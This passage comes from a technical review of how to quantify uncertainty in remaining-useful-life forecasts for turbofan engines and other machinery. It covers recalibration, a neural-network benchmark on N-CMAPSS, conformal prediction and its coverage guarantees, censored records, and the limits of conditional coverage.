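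*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) reports Gaussian process intervals that are wide at first and become narrower as a compressor accumulates service hours. It concludes from their coverage over all test windows that they reflect the uncertainty accurately "at each lifecycle stage". Coverage pooled over all windows cannot establish this because it can hide poor coverage in some of them, as dropout's poor coverage of takeoff temperatures showed.

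### Recalibrating a finished model

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow or too wide, an analyst can correct them without retraining it. Kuleshov and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a method that works with any model that gives a predictive distribution F:

1. For each held-out unit, calculate the PIT value, F(y).
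2. For each probability p, find the share of units with a PIT value of at most p.
3. Fit a rising curve R through these shares. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which assumes only that the curve never falls.
4. For a new unit, replace F(y) with R(F(y)).

Suppose 24 of 200 held-out engines failed before the model's 5% point. Then R(0.05) is 0.12, and the model's stated 5% becomes 12%. To find the true 5% point, the analyst looks for the probability below which only ten of the 200 PIT values fall. If that probability is 0.01, the operator should use the model's 1% point as the 5% point.

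This correction repairs errors from any source if they recur, but it uses up run-to-failure records, which are scarce. With 20 held-out engines, the corrected 5% point depends on a single failure. For small datasets, Kuleshov and colleagues suggest a form of cross-validation that uses every unit for both training and correction.

*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) argues that the method can make almost anything look calibrated. In a test on locating objects in images, random interval widths unrelated to the errors were almost perfectly calibrated after the correction. This happened because the correction adjusts the average over all cases and leaves each case's width as uninformative as before.

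The objection shows that overall calibration is not enough to judge a forecast, but the correction can still be useful. An informative forecast with a systematic bias remains informative after correction, and a proper score would distinguish it from one with random interval widths. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021), which proposes a later recalibration method, also reports the pinball loss. A fleet operator should check the corrected intervals separately for each type of duty, because a single correction curve cannot fix intervals that are too narrow for some engines and too wide for others.

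### The 2023 benchmark on N-CMAPSS

Basora and colleagues compared six methods that all used the same basic network and output both a mean and a variance. Three were Bayesian networks that differed in how they sampled the weights (radial, local reparametrization and Flipout). Another was an ensemble of five plain mean–variance networks. They trained on 33 simulated engines from the first five N-CMAPSS sets and tested on 21.

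| Method | Typical error (RMSE, cycles) | Stated standard deviation (cycles) | Calibration error | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean–variance network | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0.049 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Ensemble of five | 8.2 | 10.7 | 0.063 | 2.4 | about 7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.5 | 11.3 | 0.071 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Bayesian, radial | 8.6 | 9.5 | 0.051 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
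| Bayesian, local reparametrization | 8.6 | 9.0 | 0.076 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Bayesian, Flipout | 8.2 | 8.6 | 0.089 | 5.0 | 20.6 |

A calibration error of 0.05 means that observed frequencies typically differed from stated probabilities by about 5 percentage points. (Basora and colleagues define the third column as an average variance, but the numbers make sense only as standard deviations.)

All six methods were nearly equally accurate but differed in their uncertainty estimates. The ensemble and dropout overstated uncertainty, with predicted standard deviations about 30% above the typical error. Flipout's intervals had about the right average width but the worst calibration, so they must have been too narrow for some engines and too wide for others. The plain mean–variance network took the least time to train and had the lowest calibration error. However, its lead over the radial network and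 the ensemble is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the test set had only 21 engines.

Basora and colleagues complain that the logarithmic score favours cautious models. The score is proper, so correct forecasts have the best expected score, but it penalises overconfidence more than excess caution. Halving the correct standard deviation worsens the expected score about two and a half times as much as doubling it. This asymmetry looks like an advantage for a safety-critical machine.

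They also divided the total uncertainty into noise and uncertainty about the model's weights. Noise was by far the larger part and shrank as engines aged, while uncertainty about the weights stayed roughly constant. The latter result agrees with the constant width of dropout intervals without a noise term, which leave out the larger part of the uncertainty. The division may be imprecise, however. Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou, citing a tutorial by Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, warn that the two kinds often occur together and are hard to separate.

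Wider intervals tended to accompany larger errors. When Basora and colleagues kept only the forecasts with the smallest estimated uncertainty, every method's error fell. The training data included engines with fan faults, but these were still the hardest to predict. All six methods gave them wider intervals, and those intervals were the best calibrated of any set.

Three other test engines degraded in ways that went beyond anything in the training data. The prediction errors for these engines were large, so their intervals should have been wide, but all six methods gave them slightly narrower intervals than the other engines. The Bayesian and mean–variance networks had some of their worst calibration on these three. The methods widened their intervals for a difficult kind of engine only if they had trained on that kind. Three engines are a small sample, but all six methods erred in the same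 direction.

The Bayesian and mean–variance networks were also far too confident about engines on ordinary long-haul flights, which made up 62% of the training data, but were very well calibrated on short flights. Plentiful data therefore did not ensure good intervals. One possible cause is that the researchers split windows of sensor data at random, so the validation windows came from the same 33 engines as the training windows. A network could therefore fit the peculiarities of those engines without this showing up in validation.

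### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking RUL Prediction* (Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou, 2025) argues that most dropout-based forecasts understate uncertainty because users choose low dropout rates. It compares a hidden semi-Markov model with a network that has a dropout rate of 0.2 and a noise term. The semi-Markov model describes an engine's life as a sequence of seven damage states that the sensors reveal only indirectly. The time spent in each state follows a Weibull distribution, and remaining life is the time left in the current state plus the time in all later ones. If an engine passes through one state unusually fast, the model shortens its estimate of the time in the next. The model represents differences among engines but not uncertainty about its own parameters.

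On 16 test engines from FD001, the 95% intervals covered 98% of outcomes for the network and 97% for the semi-Markov model. The low dropout rate therefore did not make the network's intervals too narrow, probably because most of their width came from the noise term. On FD003, which adds a fan fault that neither model had trained on, coverage fell to 72% for the network and 82% for the semi-Markov model.

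The network's CRPS stayed at 14.7 in the second test while its typical error rose from 34 to 83 cycles. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the CRPS of a normal forecast is at least about 0.6 times its absolute error, so the coverage figures are better evidence of what happened. The semi-Markov model also needed far less data. It stayed accurate with only two training engines, whereas the network became less accurate with fewer than 14.

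Karlsson and colleagues tested three methods on real milling machines. A sensor bar measured how far each machine's path strayed from a perfect circle, and service reports gave the dates of faults. Each test involved predicting a single fault. The table gives the typical error in weeks, then the reliability score, where 0 is perfect.

| Test | Dropout | Variational inference | Ensemble of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
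| Second fault on the same machine | 1.3, 0.16 | 2.9, 0.27 | 1.7, 0.07 |
| Fault on another machine, first pair | 8.2, 0.41 | 8.0, 0.47 | 8.2, 0.41 |
| Fault on another machine, second pair | 3.0, 0.33 | 11.9, 0.50 | 3.0, 0.05 |

The ensemble was the best calibrated or tied for best every time, but it took about 100 times as long to train as dropout. All three methods failed on the first pair of machines, although the researchers had chosen machines with similar faults and measurements. In the last test, variational inference got the worst possible reliability score, 0.5, which means that its intervals contained practically no outcomes at any level.

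None of these forecasts included a noise term. The ensemble probably scored well anyway because, with only one earlier fault to learn from, its 100 networks gave predictions that differed enough to make up for the missing term. As records accumulated, those differences would no longer be enough. The test was also easier than real use. Measurements were often months apart, and the researchers filled in weekly values by linear interpolation, so a value for a given week depended partly on a later measurement that an operator would not yet have.

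Physical models handle scarce data differently, by using data from similar units. Jia, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Model-based Prognostics*, first fit the degradation equation to each past unit separately. They treat the resulting parameters as draws from a normal distribution and estimate its mean and spread. For a new unit, they start with this distribution and update it with the unit's measurements. Finally, they draw samples of the updated parameters and run the degradation equation with each sample until it reaches the failure threshold.

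Jia and colleagues used data from six cracked aluminium joints as the starting point for forecasting the remaining life of a seventh. The mean of the forecast was close to the true value of 4,001 cycles. When they started from published values for the same material instead, the predicted range of crack lengths was wider but still missed some of the measurements. This is evidence against Sankararaman and Goebel's view that variation across specimens is "spurious" for a unit in service.

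The method did less well in the battery test, which used three past batteries to forecast the remaining life of a fourth. For much of the period between cycles 20 and 55, the true remaining life lay outside the 95% interval, though it returned to the interval as more measurements arrived. Three batteries give a poor idea of how much batteries vary, and the equation did not describe the irregular jumps in measured capacity. The framework includes an error term of about 2% for such jumps, but this term treats each deviation as independent noise, so it cannot account for an equation whose long-term trend is wrong.

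No family of methods is consistently best. Ensembles had the best calibration on the milling machines, but their intervals were too wide on N-CMAPSS and covered about a third of the turbine temperatures. Dropout also gave intervals that were too wide on N-CMAPSS, but its intervals missed far too many engines in the two C-MAPSS subsets with six operating conditions. Plain mean–variance networks were the most consistent, performing well on both N-CMAPSS and the turbine data with little computation, although they too were overconfident about unfamiliar engines. Whether a model includes a noise term predicts its coverage better than which family it belongs to. For an operator with a few dozen run-to-failure records, a mean–variance network recalibrated on held-out engines seems a sensible first choice. With only a handful of records, a physical or semi-Markov model is probably safer.

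## Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

Training a neural network does not guarantee that its 90% intervals will contain 90% of future failures. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, adds this guarantee to any model, however inaccurate, by using held-out units to set the width of the intervals. It makes no assumption about the distribution of failure times, but it does assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the held-out units and the new one carries no information. Engine records often violate this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out units, so when there are few units, the intervals from a particular set can cover well under 90% of future failures.

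### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the run-to-failure records into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. Forecast the remaining life of each of the n calibration units and give each forecast a score, usually the size of its error.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q.
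5. For a new unit, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose the forecasts for nine calibration engines were wrong by −14, −11, −6, −2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 17 cycles (positive if the engine failed earlier than predicted). The absolute errors, in order, are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 17. For an 80% interval, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 14. If the model predicts that a new engine will fail after 50 cycles, its interval is 36 to 64. For a 90% interval, k is 9 and the interval is 33 to 67. For a 95% interval, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the algorithm sets q to infinity and the interval contains every possible failure time.

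An analyst who needs only a lower bound keeps the signs of the errors and sorts them from −14 to 17. The eighth smallest error, 9, gives an 80% lower bound of 41 cycles, and the largest, 17, gives a 90% lower bound of 33 cycles.

### Why ranking the errors guarantees coverage

The proof applies to forecast errors the ranking argument used earlier for ten tested lifetimes:

1. Add the new engine's score, which nobody knows yet, to the n calibration scores. If the n + 1 engines are exchangeable and the model was trained on none of them, their scores are exchangeable too.
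2. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, assuming no ties.
3. The new engine's failure falls inside the interval exactly when its score is no larger than q, which means that it ranks among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.
4. The probability of this is k/(n + 1). Because k was rounded up, that is at least 1 − α, and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1).

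In the example, the 80% interval has a coverage of exactly 8 in 10. Ties can only increase coverage.

The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. A model that predicts 50 cycles for every engine also gets valid intervals, but they are very wide. However, the calibration engines must be separate from the training engines, because a new engine's error would usually rank near the top among errors on training engines.

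*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) describes the same method as a series of hypothesis tests, one for each possible failure time. The p-value of a candidate time is the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the candidate's score. In the example, failure at cycle 70 would give a score of 20, which is larger than all nine calibration scores. The p-value for cycle 70 is therefore 1/10, too low for an 80% interval to include that cycle.

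The guarantee is an average in two respects. It is marginal, meaning that it averages over all engines, so it can hold for a fleet while failing for a particular kind of engine. It also averages over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn, as Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) point out in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Basic split conformal prediction gives every engine an interval of the same width. One remedy is to train a second model to predict the size of the error and to divide each calibration error by its predicted size before sorting. If the k-th smallest ratio is 1.6, an engine with a predicted error of 15 cycles gets an interval of ±24 cycles, and one with a predicted error of 4 cycles gets ±6.4.

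Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2019, starts instead from a model that already estimates a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each unit. The score of a calibration unit that failed at time y is

max(l − y, y − u).

The score is the distance by which the failure fell outside the interval, or a negative number if it fell inside. With bounds of 40 and 60, a failure at 37 scores 3 and a failure at 55 scores −5. The analyst again takes the k-th smallest score, subtracts it from every lower bound and adds it to every upper bound. If that score is 4, a raw interval of 45 to 52 becomes 41 to 56. If it is negative, the raw intervals were too wide and the correction narrows them. The ranking argument still applies, and interval widths can still differ between engines.

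The guarantee covers both kinds of miss together, so a valid 90% interval could have all of its misses on the early side. An asymmetric form of CQR prevents this by correcting each bound separately. Robinson divides the permitted error α with a ratio r:

α(lower) = α/(1 + r), α(upper) = αr/(1 + r).

With α at 10% and r at 3, at most 2.5% of units should fail before the lower bound and at most 7.5% after the upper one. The analyst calculates l − y for every calibration unit, takes the score at the 97.5% rank, and moves all the lower bounds earlier by that amount. The analyst corrects the upper bounds separately, using y − u. The ranking argument holds for each bound, so total coverage is still at least 90%. Separate corrections are useful even when r is 1, because they limit early misses to 5%, while a single shared correction only makes that rate likely.

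### Tests on the simulated engines

Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2023) describe their paper, *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, as the first study of conformal prediction for remaining life. They applied several conformal methods to a neural network and to boosted decision trees on all four C-MAPSS subsets, at nominal coverage levels from 75% to 90%. They held out about 10% of the training engines for calibration and repeated each experiment with 15 random splits.

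CQR gave the narrowest intervals on average. The best average coverage came from a method that gives calibration cases more weight the closer they are to the test case in engine age. A case d cycles away gets a weight of 0.99 to the power d, so a gap of 69 cycles halves its influence. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier included this method because readings from a degrading engine come in a definite order, which violates exchangeability. Its coverage guarantee is weaker than the usual one by an amount that depends on how far the data depart from exchangeability.

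*Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals* (*Sensors*, April 2026) shows how much correction a quantile network can need. The nominal level is 80%, and the table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training and test data | Coverage before CQR | Coverage after | Width before (cycles) | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 for both | 59.0% | 80.0% | 22.8 | 33.8 |
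| FD002 for both | 72.2% | 79.3% | 33.3 | 37.2 |
| Trained on FD001, tested on FD002 | 69.6% | 80.6% | 43.1 | 51.0 |
| Trained on FD002, tested on FD001 | 59.3% | 80.3% | 25.2 | 40.9 |

In the last two rows, a small group of labelled engines from the new subset supplied both the network's extra training data and the calibration windows. These rows therefore do not test conditions that the operator did not expect. The proof also requires that no engine be used for both training and calibration. Since coverage ended close to 80%, any overlap probably did little harm.

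The correction can also overshoot. When the researchers trained a simpler version of the network on FD002 and tested it on FD001, CQR raised coverage from 60% to 91%, above the 80% target, and doubled the width of the intervals. With 100 test engines, chance is unlikely to explain an excess of 11 percentage points, so the calibration windows were probably harder to predict than the test cases.

Robinson tested the asymmetric form. The method cuts each engine's record into windows of 30 cycles, summarizes each window with statistics such as averages and trends, and predicts remaining life with boosted decision trees. Its point forecasts had a typical error (RMSE) of 13.3 to 16.9 cycles, and its average error was the second lowest in a comparison with seven neural networks. Robinson held out 30% of the training engines to calibrate the intervals and used cross-validation on the rest to choose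 r from 2, 3 and 4, comparing the reduction in early failures with the increase in width. The chosen value was 2 for the subsets with one operating condition and 3 for those with six.

The table compares symmetric with asymmetric CQR at a nominal level of 90%. An early failure is one that came before the lower bound.

| Subset | Early failures permitted (asymmetric) | Early failures, symmetric | Early failures, asymmetric | Coverage, symmetric and asymmetric | Mean width, symmetric and asymmetric |
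|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 3.3% | 5 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 93%, 92% | 46.7, 47.6 |
| FD002 | 2.5% | 16 of 259 | 9 of 259 | 90%, 91% | 47.5, 50.7 |
| FD003 | 3.3% | 8 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 87%, 88% | 38.2, 42.2 |
| FD004 | 2.5% | 16 of 248 | 5 of 248 | 91%, 92% | 56.2, 58.5 |
| Total | 2.7% | 45 of 707 | 22 of 707 | 91%, 91% | 49.1, 51.8 |

Early misses fell from 45 with the symmetric intervals to 22, but late misses rose from 22 to 40, so total coverage was almost unchanged. The average interval became about 5% wider.

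The reduction in early failures is close to what the method guarantees. Splitting the permitted error evenly would allow about 35 early failures among 707 engines, and the stricter asymmetric limits allow about 19. Any operator could get a similar reduction by using a 97% lower bound instead of a 95% one. Average interval width also understates the lost operating time. An operator who acts on the lower bound loses one cycle of use for each cycle the bound moves earlier, but if the upper bound also moves earlier, the interval widens by less than that.

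Robinson's coverage figures are probably somewhat too high. Dividing the mean interval widths by the normalized widths, which Robinson also reports, gives a range of about 119 cycles for the true values in every subset. This suggests that Robinson capped the test labels at 125 cycles, as well as the training labels. Capping makes true values less likely to fall above the upper bound, but it should hardly affect the count of early failures, because an engine with more than 125 cycles left is very unlikely to fail before its lower bound.

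### The engine as the unit of calibration

Robinson treats each window as a separate example. An average FD001 engine runs for 206 cycles, and successive windows start 5 to 20 cycles apart, so each engine supplies about 10 to 36 windows. The 30 calibration engines therefore provide several hundred scores. These scores are not exchangeable with the score of a new engine, because errors tend to recur across windows from the same engine.

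Suppose, as an extreme case, that ten calibration engines supply 200 windows each and that the error is the same in every window of an engine. For a 99% lower bound, the formula selects the 1,981st of the 2,000 sorted errors, which belongs to the engine with the largest overestimate. A new engine has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding that error, so the real rate of early failure is about 9% instead of the stated 1%. If the analyst had entered ten engines into the formula instead of 2,000 windows, k would have been 11. There are only ten errors to select from, so ten engines cannot support a 99% bound.

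Robinson acknowledges that engine records are only approximately exchangeable, and recommends judging coverage by results on held-out engines instead of relying on the theorem. This works well for the 90% level, which a few hundred test engines are enough to check, but it helps much less with a bound on rare failures.

Statisticians have studied the same problem with pupils in classrooms and repeated measurements of patients. The simplest solution, from Dunn and colleagues, is to draw one observation at random from each group. If the groups are exchangeable, so are the drawn observations, and the ordinary proof applies with n equal to the number of groups. This discards most of the data, and another draw would give a different interval. Averaging the p-values over many draws makes the result more stable but lowers the guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval to 80%, although coverage in practice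 stayed close to 90%.

Lee and colleagues keep every observation and change the weights. With K calibration engines, each engine gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its windows. The remaining 1/(K + 1) represents the new engine and is assigned to an infinite error. The cutoff q is the point below which 90% of the total weight lies. With 30 engines, q is the 93rd percentile of the observed errors, with each engine weighted equally. Coverage is then between 90% and 96.5%.

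The proof also requires the observations within each group to be exchangeable, but an engine's windows run in order from new to worn out. An analyst can meet this requirement by shuffling the windows. The guarantee then applies to a forecast made at a random moment in the life of a previously unseen engine. It does not ensure the same coverage for forecasts made shortly before failure.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to groups that have already produced a few outcomes, such as a survey area where some residents have replied. The analyst can use these early outcomes to adapt the interval to the group. An engine in service has only one outcome of interest, its failure, so the extension does not help with engines. It might suit a pump that has failed and returned to service several times, if repair restores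 it to the same condition each time.

### What thirty calibration engines can guarantee

Suppose an operator has 30 calibration engines and takes one score from each. For a 90% interval, k is 27.9 rounded up to 28, so average coverage is 28/31, or 90.3%. The operator will calibrate only once, however, and the coverage from that particular set may be above or below this average.

If F is the distribution function of the scores, the realised coverage of an interval with cutoff q is F(q). Like the PIT values of correct forecasts, the values F(score) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that the scores are independent and continuous. Realised coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which has a beta distribution with

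mean k/(n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k) / [(n + 1)²(n + 2)].

With n = 30 and k = 28, the standard deviation of the true coverage is √(28 × 3 / (31² × 32)) = 0.052, or about 5 percentage points. Around 15% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 85%, and 4% give one below 80%. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point would take about 900 engines. With ten engines, roughly the number that Javanmardi and Hüllermeier held out in the two smaller subsets, the standard deviation is 8 points. Their averages over 15 divisions describe the method well, but do not show how much the coverage could vary for an operator with a single calibration set.

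An operator who wants more assurance can set q to the largest of the 30 scores instead of the 28th smallest. True coverage is then below 90% only if all 30 scores lie in the lowest 90% of the score distribution, which has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The operator can therefore be 96% confident that the interval covers at least 90% of future engines. This is a tolerance interval, as defined earlier, for the forecast errors.

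Rare failures set a harder limit. The most cautious lower bound that 30 scores can provide uses the largest overestimate among the calibration engines. A new engine's overestimate has a 1 in 31 chance of being the largest of all 31, in which case the engine fails before its bound. In general, the algorithm gives a finite correction only if k is no greater than n, which requires

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or equivalently n ≥ 1/α − 1.

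With 30 engines, α cannot be lower than 1/31, or 3.2%. Below that, the correction is infinite and the only valid lower bound on remaining life is zero. An α of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 engines that have run to failure, but all four C-MAPSS subsets together contain 709 training engines. Requirements for safety-critical systems can be far stricter than 1 in 1,000.

Adding a safety margin to the largest overestimate does not remove this limit, because without an assumption about the distribution, the next record error could exceed the last one by any amount. A better model makes the errors smaller and the bound later, but it does not reduce the number of engines needed. To go below 1/(n + 1), an analyst has to assume a shape for the tail of the error distribution, and the bound's reliability then depends on that assumption.

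Robinson's limits for early failure are very close to this floor. With one score per engine, the formula would select the largest overestimate in all four subsets, where the limit is 3.3% with 30 calibration engines or 2.5% with 75 or 78. The several hundred windows make the correction look far better supported than it is.

### Using engines that did not fail

Well-maintained fleets mostly produce censored records. Standard conformal prediction cannot use them, because a unit without a known failure time has no score. In *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, Candès, Lei and Ren (2021) developed a version that can. Their examples are medical, but they name industrial life testing as another use.

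The crudest approach treats every removal as a failure. The resulting lower bound is valid, since no part fails before its recorded time, but it can be much too early. If failures and removals both occur at random at constant rates, and removals are nine times as frequent, the bound is a tenth of what it should be. Candès and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this approach for every possible distribution if it assumes only that removal and failure are unrelated among units with the same recorded characteristics. Improving on it requires some knowledge of how removals happen.

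Their method uses that knowledge as follows:

1. Choose a time limit c, such as 2,000 cycles.
2. Keep only the calibration units that were due to stay under observation for at least c cycles, whether or not they failed earlier.
3. Record each unit's life as its failure time or c, whichever is smaller. This number is known for every unit kept.
4. Calculate a conformal lower bound for the shortened life. A unit's full life is at least as long as its shortened one, so the bound is valid for the full life too.

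Selecting units this way can distort the sample. If long-haul engines are twice as likely as short-haul engines to stay under observation for 2,000 cycles, they are overrepresented in it. The method corrects this by giving each short-haul engine twice the weight of each long-haul engine. In general, a unit's weight is one divided by the probability that a unit like it stays under observation until c.

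If removal dates are unrelated to the units' lives and characteristics, no weights are needed and the guarantee is exact. Otherwise, the analyst must estimate the weights, and coverage is approximately correct in large samples if either the weights or the model's estimates of the lower bound are accurate. In simulations at the 90% level, standard survival models mostly fell short of their stated coverage, while the new method came very close to it. Bounds that treated removals as failures had enough coverage but were often near zero.

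Candès and colleagues also applied the method to 14,861 COVID-19 patients, of whom 484 had died, with a limit of 14 days and a nominal level of 99%. Censoring makes it impossible to calculate the exact coverage on real records, but the data give upper and lower bounds, which were close together and near 99%.

This means that the 999 engines need not all have failed. If 999 parts reach 2,000 cycles without failing, the next part has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing before 2,000 cycles, provided that the parts are exchangeable. Survivors count in full if the operator observed them for at least as long as the bound. A decision about the next 30 flights therefore needs engines that the operator followed for 30 flights after a sensor reading, and a large fleet has many of those. It still needs about a thousand different engines, because several readings from one engine are not separate evidence.

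The assumption that removal is unrelated to failure is doubtful, because mechanics remove parts that look worn. It can still hold if the model includes the sensor readings that prompted the removal. But if mechanics act on something unrecorded, such as an unusual noise, the parts closest to failure disappear from the data. The remaining parts then look healthier than the fleet is, and the lower bound on failure time is too late.

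The method also requires knowing how long each part would have stayed under observation, including parts that failed. A replacement schedule provides that date, but nobody can know when a mechanic would have removed a part that failed first. Candès and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem of patients who drop out of a study. Applied to maintenance, their solution is to predict the time to failure or unscheduled removal, whichever comes first, and to treat only scheduled removals and the end of the records as censoring. The bound remains valid however closely unscheduled removals are related to failure, so long as the schedule is unrelated to both among similar parts. However, this approach makes the bound earlier, especially in fleets whose mechanics remove many parts that would have lasted much longer.

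## Coverage in late life, new conditions and unseen faults

A conformal guarantee holds on average across the fleet, but safety engineers worry most about engines that are close to failure, flying in unfamiliar conditions or developing a fault that nobody has recorded.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

Let X be everything the model knows about an engine when it makes the forecast, Y the engine's remaining life and C(X) the interval. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, define two guarantees, each of which has to hold for every possible distribution of the data:

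marginal coverage: P{Y ∈ C(X)} ≥ 1 − α

conditional coverage: P{Y ∈ C(X) | X = x} ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

They give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals are never right for patients under 25. The intervals can still have 95% marginal coverage if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total and everyone else's interval is right.

Conformal prediction gives marginal coverage. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

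1. Sensor readings vary continuously, so no calibration engine has exactly the new engine's readings, x.
2. Imagine a second world in which all engines with readings in a tiny range around x fail at some arbitrary time t, and all other engines behave as before.
3. If the range is small enough, the calibration data almost certainly contain no engine from it. The method then receives the same data in both worlds and reports the same interval.
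4. The guarantee must hold in the second world too, so the interval has to contain t with a probability of at least 1 − α. This applies to every t, so the interval's average length is infinite.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the fleet. An ordinary 99% interval meets it, because a group of that size with more than 10% misses would by itself push the fleet's misses above 1%. They proved that no method can do essentially better. The formula in the previous section gives a minimum of 99 calibration engines for a 99% interval, compared with nine for a 90% interval.

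The requirement is so hard to meet partly because it applies to every group of engines, including groups whose members have nothing in common. The proofs also allow remaining life to jump arbitrarily between one sensor reading and the next, which seldom happens with real wear. If engines with similar readings have similar lives, conditional coverage can approach its target as data accumulate. But this assumption is least safe when a new fault begins.

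The problem remains when forecasting an average life instead of a single engine's. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean and median life of engines with given readings.

### Groups chosen in advance

A guarantee is still possible for groups that the analyst defines beforehand, such as short-haul and long-haul engines. The simplest method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates each group separately. At the 90% level, each group needs at least nine calibration engines, so an operator with 30 can have at most three groups. With three groups, each correction would be the largest error in its group.

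Groups may also overlap, since an engine can be both long-haul and recently overhauled. Barber and colleagues' method gives such an engine the largest correction from any of its groups, which is safe but can make the interval very wide. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a method whose randomized version achieves exact coverage in every group on a finite list, even when the groups overlap.

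In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026), ordinary conformal intervals covered 91.8% of the steels overall, but 97.9% of the weakest quarter and 75.8% of the strongest. A Gaussian process had almost the same pattern. Calibrating each quarter separately brought coverage to between 91.7% and 93.9% but made the intervals 12% wider. Part of the extra width came from having only about 22 calibration points per quarter. With 22 points, the rank formula for a 90% interval selects the 21st smallest error, which is the 95.4% point of the sample. How much the uneven coverage matters depends on whether the quarters are defined by predicted or measured strength. The same issue affects published results on engines.

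### How the label cap raises the average

The usual 125-cycle cap on C-MAPSS labels creates many easy cases. An average FD001 engine runs for 206 cycles. If an evaluator scores a forecast at the end of every 30-cycle window, 52 of the 177 windows (29%) have the label 125. A model that can detect a healthy engine will cover nearly all of them. Overall coverage of 90% then requires only 86% coverage in the windows where the engine is measurably wearing out. Conformal calibration doesn't correct this, because the calibration set contains the same easy windows. Leaving the capped windows out of both calibration and testing avoids the problem.

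### Coverage by remaining life

Robinson scored only the last window of each test engine and reported coverage at a nominal level of 90% for five ranges of true remaining life. The ranges stop at 100 cycles, so they exclude the capped labels.

| True remaining life (cycles) | FD001 | FD002 | FD003 | FD004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 92% | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| 20–40 | 87% | 77% | 89% | 90% |
| 40–60 | 90% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
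| 60–80 | 83% | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| 80–100 | 100% | 94% | 79% | 93% |

Discussing these results, Robinson mentions "localized under-coverage in early degradation stages", offset by ranges where coverage exceeds 90%. But coverage was lowest, at 77%, for FD002 engines with only 20 to 40 cycles left, and extra coverage for healthier engines does not make the intervals for these engines more reliable.

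Chance may explain some of the shortfall. Robinson gives no engine counts, but nine misses among 39 engines would produce 77% coverage. If true coverage were 90%, a range with 39 engines would have nine or more misses only about once in 75 tests. However, the table has twenty cells, and if each had 39 engines and 90% true coverage, at least one would show coverage this low nearly a quarter of the time.

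A more basic problem is that the table sorts engines by how long they actually lasted, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. Even a perfect forecaster's intervals would have uneven coverage in such a table. Suppose we know each engine's expected remaining life, m, from the sensors, m varies across the fleet as N(80, 20), and actual remaining lives follow N(m, 15). The correct 90% interval is then m ± 24.7 cycles.

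| Cycles | Coverage among engines that lasted this long | Coverage among engines with this forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71% | 90% |
| 50 | 87% | 90% |
| 80 | 96% | 90% |
| 110 | 87% | 90% |
| 130 | 71% | 90% |

Engines that lasted only 30 cycles had an average forecast of 48. Some were in poor condition and the forecast reflected this, but many were unlucky, and selecting engines with short lives selects the unlucky ones. In nearly all of the misses in that row, the engine failed before the lower bound. Robinson's 77% could therefore come from a faulty forecast, from chance or from selecting engines by how long they lasted, and the table does not show which.

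Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that judging forecasts only after extreme events can make a worse forecaster look better. They compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the perfect forecaster. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. In the engine example, moving every interval 18 cycles earlier would raise coverage from 71% to 96% among engines that lasted 30 cycles, but lower it from 90% to 67% across the whole fleet.

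Engines near failure are the ones that matter, but an operator has to use the forecast to find them. The useful measure is therefore how often engines forecast to have 30 cycles left fail before their lower bound.

### Sorting by what the operator knew

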